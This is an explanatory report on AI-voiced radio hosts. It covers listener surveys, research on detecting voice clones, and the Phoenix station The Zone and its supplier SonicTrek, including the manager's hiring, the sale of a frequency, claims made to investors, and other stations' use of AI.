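Strategic Solutions Research (SSR) surveyed Country fans for the Country Radio Seminar, an industry conference. Country Aircheck's *CRS* covered the first presentation of the survey on March 19, 2026, and Radio Ink's *Study* covered a June webinar on the survey. The consultancy Jacobs Media runs the annual Techsurvey, which first asked about AI in 2024, according to Radio World's *Techsurvey Finds Core Listeners Opposed to AI Voices*. Radio Ink's *Techsurvey* reports the 2026 results, and Radio World's *AI With Caveats* adds the results on AI music. Kill The DJ's *Are Listeners Ready for AI in Audio* describes a survey by the research firm NuVoodoo.

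| Survey | Who answered | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSR, 2026 | 1,500 US Country fans who regularly listen to radio | Human-curated or AI-generated playlists | 57% preferred human, 10% AI |
| Techsurvey, 2024 | About 29,000 core listeners in the US and Canada | Cloned voices replacing on-air talent | 75% had major concerns |
| Techsurvey, 2026 | Nearly 31,000 core listeners in the US | Main reasons for listening | 60% named hosts and shows, 53% favourite songs and artists |
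| Techsurvey, 2026 | The same people | AI-made music on their favourite station | Nearly three-quarters called it a "deal-breaker" |
| NuVoodoo | Heavy listeners to music radio | Interest in AI-generated shows | 27% were interested |

SSR found that respondents preferred human curation by nearly six to one, with a third choosing neither. The preference held across age groups, including 18- to 24-year-olds. But the question was about playlists, not hosts. Zelus says that people choose the music on The Zone, so a listener who wants human curation could be satisfied with the station's songs and still dislike its hosts.

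Respondents in the same study ranked live hosts second, behind song selection, among the features of local Country radio, according to Media Confidential's *CRS* (2026). When SSR asked what sets radio apart from streaming, 36% mentioned local personalities. One said that hearing the same presenter every morning "becomes part of your routine". These answers suggest that a station without hosts lacks something listeners value, but they don't show whether an AI host could supply it.

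The 2024 Techsurvey asked directly about cloned hosts replacing on-air talent, and opposition was consistent across demographic groups. A person might object out of sympathy for the host being replaced, but feel differently about a clone on a frequency that never had a human host.

Techsurvey's respondents are also unusual. Most come from stations' email databases, so they already like radio enough to sign up for a station's emails. In 2026 their average age was 58.4, and only 2% belonged to Generation Z. People who gave up on radio because the hosts annoyed them are unlikely to be in those databases. More experience with AI hasn't reassured respondents. Among those familiar with AI, weekly use rose from 14% to 29% between 2025 and 2026, while the share who found its progress alarming stayed at 68%.

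Jacobs Media also tested slogans. One saying that radio is free and needs no subscription appealed to 72%, compared with 63% for "Our Music Is Curated By People, Not Bots" and 62% for "Guaranteed Human." The slogan about curation would be true of The Zone if Zelus's account of its music is right.

Although NuVoodoo's 27% looks low beside these figures, a 250-watt station doesn't need to attract most of Phoenix. Interest was higher among heavy podcast listeners, at 37%. The researchers thought people would choose shows more for being entertaining, relevant or informative than for who or what voiced them. An older SmithGeiger survey of more than 800 Americans, which Radio World reported in 2024, found that 86% preferred hosts who "feel authentic", though a good enough clone might feel authentic to someone who doesn't know what it is.

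Listeners' stated preferences can also differ from what they listen to. In SSR's sample, 79% used streaming services, where software compiles many of the playlists. More than half named too many commercials as their main dislike about radio, yet all of them still listened regularly. CADA's ratings in Sydney measure what people listened to, but those listeners didn't know that Thy was synthetic.

The station could test the question properly on an online stream. It would play everyone the same songs and scripts, randomly assign each listener to a human presenter or a labelled clone of that presenter, and record how long people stayed. A third group with no host would test the supporters' main claim, that an AI host is better than none.

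### Can listeners hear the difference?

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, published in PLOS One in 2025, Nadine Lavan and colleagues played people recordings of real speakers, clones of real speakers and AI voices that weren't based on a particular person, and asked which were human. Listeners judged 62% of the real voices to be human, 58% of the clones and 41% of the other AI voices.

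Someone who heard equal numbers of real voices and clones would therefore be right about 52% of the time (the average of 62% for real voices and 42% for clones), compared with 50% for tossing a coin. The word "hyperrealistic" in the title refers to an effect found with AI-generated faces, which people sometimes judge to be human more often than photographs of real faces, but listeners didn't judge the clones to be human more often than the real voices.

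Another experiment is closer to the situation of a Phoenix listener who remembers Malvey. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid asked people whether two recordings came from the same speaker. When one was real and the other was a clone of that person's voice, people said they matched about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, people correctly identified clones only about 60% of the time.

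Fakes could be harder to detect on the radio than in these tests because commuters, unlike the participants, aren't listening for them. But detection could also be easier, since a regular listener hears the same host for weeks and may notice repetition, as Stephanie Coombes did with Thy. Short clips also give little sense of the writing, which Ross found the weaker part of The Zone's breaks.

If listeners can't tell AI hosts from human ones, surveys of how much AI they have heard mostly measure what they believe. In 2024 Futuri found that 20% of radio listeners thought they already listened to a station that used AI. *Study* (Coats, 2026) reported that in November 2026 only 10% of people who had listened to AM/FM radio in the past month said they had heard fully AI-generated content on it, the lowest figure among 17 media. Radio may well contain less AI than social media, but the survey would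 miss any AI hosts that listeners took for people.

Stations that want listeners to know whether their hosts are AI therefore have to tell them, and how often they do so matters. If a station identifies its hosts as AI once an hour, someone who tunes in at a random moment for a 20-minute drive has a one-in-three chance of hearing the announcement. Reaching every such driver would take an announcement every 20 minutes, the interval Keaten reported for Couleur 3's reminders in 2023. iHeart's hourly "Guaranteed Human" identification would miss two-thirds of these drivers, though its stations can add the slogan between songs.

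## The station and its supplier since the launch

In April 2026, three months after the launch, Zelus appointed Mike O'Donnell as station manager of The Zone. O'Donnell had helped build the original KZON in the 1990s and 2000s. The hosts were still all AI when he arrived, according to Radio Ink's *Phoenix's AI Radio Station Welcomes Human Manager*.

O'Donnell started his career at 91X in San Diego, according to RAMP's *Mike OD Back in The Zone*. He then worked in sales and management at the first Zone, where he also hosted a weekend reggae show. Later he ran two other Phoenix stations, KEDJ and KKFR (which Zelus now owns), and several in Flagstaff. After that he spent 15 years outside radio, producing concerts, festivals and promotional events for brands.

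### What the human manager does

His job is mostly to bring in money. In an interview published on April 20 in HMA Public Relations' *#MediaMonday*, O'Donnell said he was telling the station's former advertisers that the brand had returned. He wants to sell them partnerships, live events and campaigns "that go far beyond traditional spot advertising" (ordinary commercials). A brewery might, for example, sponsor a concert, an on-air ticket contest and a beer tent at the show.

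An AI host can't attend these events. On most stations, presenters introduce bands on stage and meet customers at car dealerships, and advertisers pay extra for these appearances. The Zone has to send somebody else, though a manager with 15 years in concert promotion can at least organise the event. The real Kevin Malvey could also appear, but a licence for his voice wouldn't necessarily oblige him to.

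O'Donnell said the old Zone's listeners had asked for its return. Those who were in their twenties and thirties then are now in what he called the "30/40/50 Club", and many make the decisions at local businesses, so he sees them as possible clients too. His age range is slightly generous, since someone who was 25 in 1996 turned 55 in 2026, a year past the 25-to-54 group that radio advertisers most often pay to reach.

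O'Donnell also told HMA that The Zone had come back "with some of the original jocks". Only Malvey is known to fit that description, and listeners hear a voice model of him. O'Donnell mentioned AI once, as something the media increasingly use behind the scenes, but didn't say that The Zone's hosts were synthetic. A reader who knew nothing else about the station would think that Malvey and his old colleagues were presenting in person.

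Hiring O'Donnell as manager doesn't change who is on the air, because SonicTrek supplies the hosts and he looks after the business. He could revive his reggae show by recording it and adding it to the same automation log as the AI breaks. That would take a couple of hours a week and end the all-AI lineup, but neither he nor Cutchall mentioned such a plan when they announced the appointment. Cutchall talked about turning the station into "something meaningful and profitable", which suggests that it was not yet profitable in April.

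### Is The Zone still on the air?

The Zone is probably still broadcasting at 94.9, but its lineup as of December 2026 is harder to confirm. Radio Ink's April report is the latest firm evidence that every host was AI. Later news about Zelus mainly concerns its other stations.

There have been no reports of a new format at 94.9. That is fairly good evidence that The Zone has survived, since RadioInsight and its competitors follow format changes closely, even on translators, and had written about this station several times. The lack of reports of a new presenter is much weaker evidence that the lineup is unchanged, because a station can replace one AI voice with another, or add a voice-tracked weekend show, without issuing a press release. The four original AI hosts may still fill the whole schedule, or a person may have joined them.

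### What a missing rating means

Trade coverage of The Zone since the launch cites no ratings from Nielsen, which measures American radio audiences. The station may still have listeners even if Nielsen has never published a rating for it.

In Phoenix, Nielsen recruits a panel of residents to carry small meters, which detect inaudible codes in a station's sound. A station can be missing from the public figures for several reasons:

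- It may not have the equipment that adds the code to its programme. An HD2 subchannel needs its own code, because it carries different audio from the main station.
- It may not subscribe to Nielsen. The tables that Nielsen releases to the public leave out stations that don't pay.
- Its audience may be too small to meet Nielsen's minimum for reporting.

Only the last of these indicates how popular a station is, and even a published figure can be misleading for a translator, because Nielsen reports a station's share of all radio listening in the metropolitan area, including places the signal doesn't reach. If a quarter of Phoenix's radio listening happened where 94.9 comes in clearly, and The Zone got 2% of that listening, its share for the whole area would be 0.5% (0.25 × 2%). A full-power station that was equally popular across the whole area would have a share of 2%.

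Small audiences are also hard to measure. If 1,500 people carried meters and 1% of them heard The Zone in a given week, the estimate would depend on 15 people and could drop noticeably if one of them went on holiday.

The Zone's ratings wouldn't show what listeners think of AI hosts, because the music, name and presentation all changed on the same morning, when it replaced The Wow Factor on 94.9. A comparison would be more informative if Zelus later put a human host on one shift and changed nothing else.

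O'Donnell can sell some advertising without ratings. National advertisers usually want them, but a restaurant owner can count how many customers mention the station. Response to event campaigns is easier to measure because the sponsor can see how many people came.

### Zelus sells 97.5

Venta (2026) reported on July 22 in *Good News Broadcasting Network Acquires Hot 97.5 Phoenix* that Zelus was selling KMVA, its station at 97.5, for $1.5 million. That is 46% of what Zelus had agreed to pay for the whole Phoenix group two years earlier.

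Because Hot was already on both 97.5 and 103.9, Zelus could sell one frequency and keep the format. In October, as the buyer prepared to complete the purchase, Zelus renamed the station "Hot 103.9" and began directing listeners to the frequency it was keeping, Venta reported. A banner on the Hot 97.5/103.9 website read "Reset Your Preset".

The Zone is a subchannel of 103.9, which Zelus kept, so neither the sale nor the rebranding required any change to The Zone. If Zelus had sold 103.9 instead, it would have had to rent the subchannel from the new owner or feed 94.9 from one of its other stations.

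Zelus moved the KZON call sign to 95.1 in November, which could mean that it is preparing to put The Zone there, where the signal would be far stronger. But Zelus had to take the call sign off 103.9 anyway to make room for KMVA, and owners often keep a valuable call sign on a spare station so that competitors can't take it. Zelus might therefore have moved it to 95.1 even if it had no plans for The Zone.

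Nothing in the coverage of the sale connects it with AI or with The Zone's results.

### SonicTrek looks for more customers

SonicTrek had hired Cat Thomas shortly before The Zone went on the air. Venta (2026), in *Cat Thomas Joins SonicTrek*, reported on January 7 that Thomas, who had been operations manager of Beasley Media's Las Vegas stations until the previous August, would handle marketing and recruit both affiliates and voices. The idea of "combining real talent with AI-curated content" attracted Thomas, according to Barrett Media's *Cat Thomas Joins SonicTrek.ai as Director of Marketing, AI Affiliate/Talent Relations*.

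Eleven months after its launch, The Zone is still the only station publicly known to have bought a SonicTrek format. Others may have signed without an announcement, particularly in small towns. But SonicTrek has a strong reason to publicise a second customer, since station owners are more willing to try something other owners have tried.

The company has meanwhile added a smaller product. Its Media Pilot service sells AI-generated local content for a single daypart, such as evenings, to stations that want to keep their format. SonicTrek described the service to investors in a briefing recorded on August 26, 2026 and listed as Force Family Office's *SonicTrek AI*. (A family office is a firm that manages a wealthy family's money.)

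An owner has to change much less to use Media Pilot than to adopt a complete format. A station with a successful morning show wouldn't give up its name and music to get an AI host, but it might try one from 7 p.m. to midnight. Futuri, SonicTrek's technology partner, already sells a similar service.

It is harder to save money on one shift than on a whole day. A five-hour evening shift with four breaks an hour needs 20 breaks, which a human host could record in about 27 minutes. At the median announcer's wage, that recording time costs about $3,000 a year. SonicTrek would have to charge less than that or persuade owners that fresher local information is worth the extra money.

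Media Pilot also makes the argument about jobs more pointed, because an owner could buy it to stop paying whoever records the evening now.

### The claims made to investors

In the August briefing, SonicTrek promised to restore the local personalities that radio has lost, "at a fraction of the cost". It put the American radio industry at $12.5 billion and said its two products address a "multi-billion-dollar opportunity" within commercial radio. The listing includes no customer names. It also carries a disclaimer, common in such material, that nobody guarantees the information is accurate or complete.

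American radio stations pay their announcers about $855 million a year in total, going by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' headcount and average pay for 2024. A multi-billion-dollar opportunity means at least $2 billion, more than twice that. If SonicTrek replaced every announcer for a quarter of their pay, it would take in only about $214 million a year.

Wages don't set a strict limit, because SonicTrek's formats also include music programming and imaging. The company might also take a share of the advertising on stations that now earn very little. But to reach $2 billion, it would need 16% of the whole industry, which it sizes at $12.5 billion. The company told investors that it could use the same technology in a separate market, audio channels built around online creators.

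### Manna

On October 20, 2026, SonicTrek introduced its seventh format, Manna, led by Rob Wagman, a veteran programmer and consultant. *Rob Wagman Joins SonicTrek To Launch 'Manna' Christian Format* (Venta, 2026) describes the format as Christian Hot AC. Hot AC, or Hot Adult Contemporary, is upbeat, mostly recent pop for adults.

SonicTrek is again selling localization. According to Radio Ink's *Rob Wagman to Lead SonicTrek's New AI CCM Format* (2026), Manna is built around music and talent specific to each market. Large Christian networks such as K-LOVE broadcast the same programme on hundreds of signals, so a format that carried news of a church supper in one town would offer something they don't. "Talent" could mean local presenters who license their voices, or AI voices chosen to suit each city. If SonicTrek had to record and pay new people in every market, it would lose some of its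 cost advantage.

Christian music is a hard format for AI hosts because presenters often talk about their own faith. An AI host can easily read a Bible verse or announce a charity drive, but a story about how prayer helped it through a bad week would be invented, unless it came from the person who licensed the voice. Many Christian stations also rely on donations, and listeners may expect the person asking for their money to believe in the cause.

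### AI hosts at other American stations

No other American broadcast station is known to have adopted an all-AI lineup of hosts since January 2026, though a small one could have done so unnoticed. The other known examples use AI for part of the schedule or alongside a human host.

Futuri advertises its AI hosts with undated testimonials from two broadcasters. Howard Toole, who runs Rome Radio Partners, says his company uses an AI voice called Gunner to avoid going "dark overnight", meaning without a host. Gunner lets the station sound live when nobody is in the building. Fred Woak, program director of WYFM in Youngstown, Ohio, calls Futuri's system "the missing personality from my radio station" and looks forward to using it for artist-themed weekends. Futuri chose these comments to sell its product, so they show that some programmers like it but not how many tried it and gave it up.

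José 97.5, a Los Angeles station owned by the Spanish-language media company Entravision, uses AI more prominently. Its show *Al Aire y Sin Permiso* ("On the Air and Without Permission") pairs a human host, GeeGee Guzman, with an AI personality called Coyotec. *Entravision Says Its AI On-Air Experiment Is Working in LA* (Coats, 2026) reports that the company credits the show with gains among Hispanic men. Entravision is judging its own experiment, though, and the audience may have come for Guzman, the hosts' banter or the music. Guzman can also rescue a failed joke or correct Coyotec's mistakes immediately, while The Zone's AI hosts have no human partner on the air to do that.
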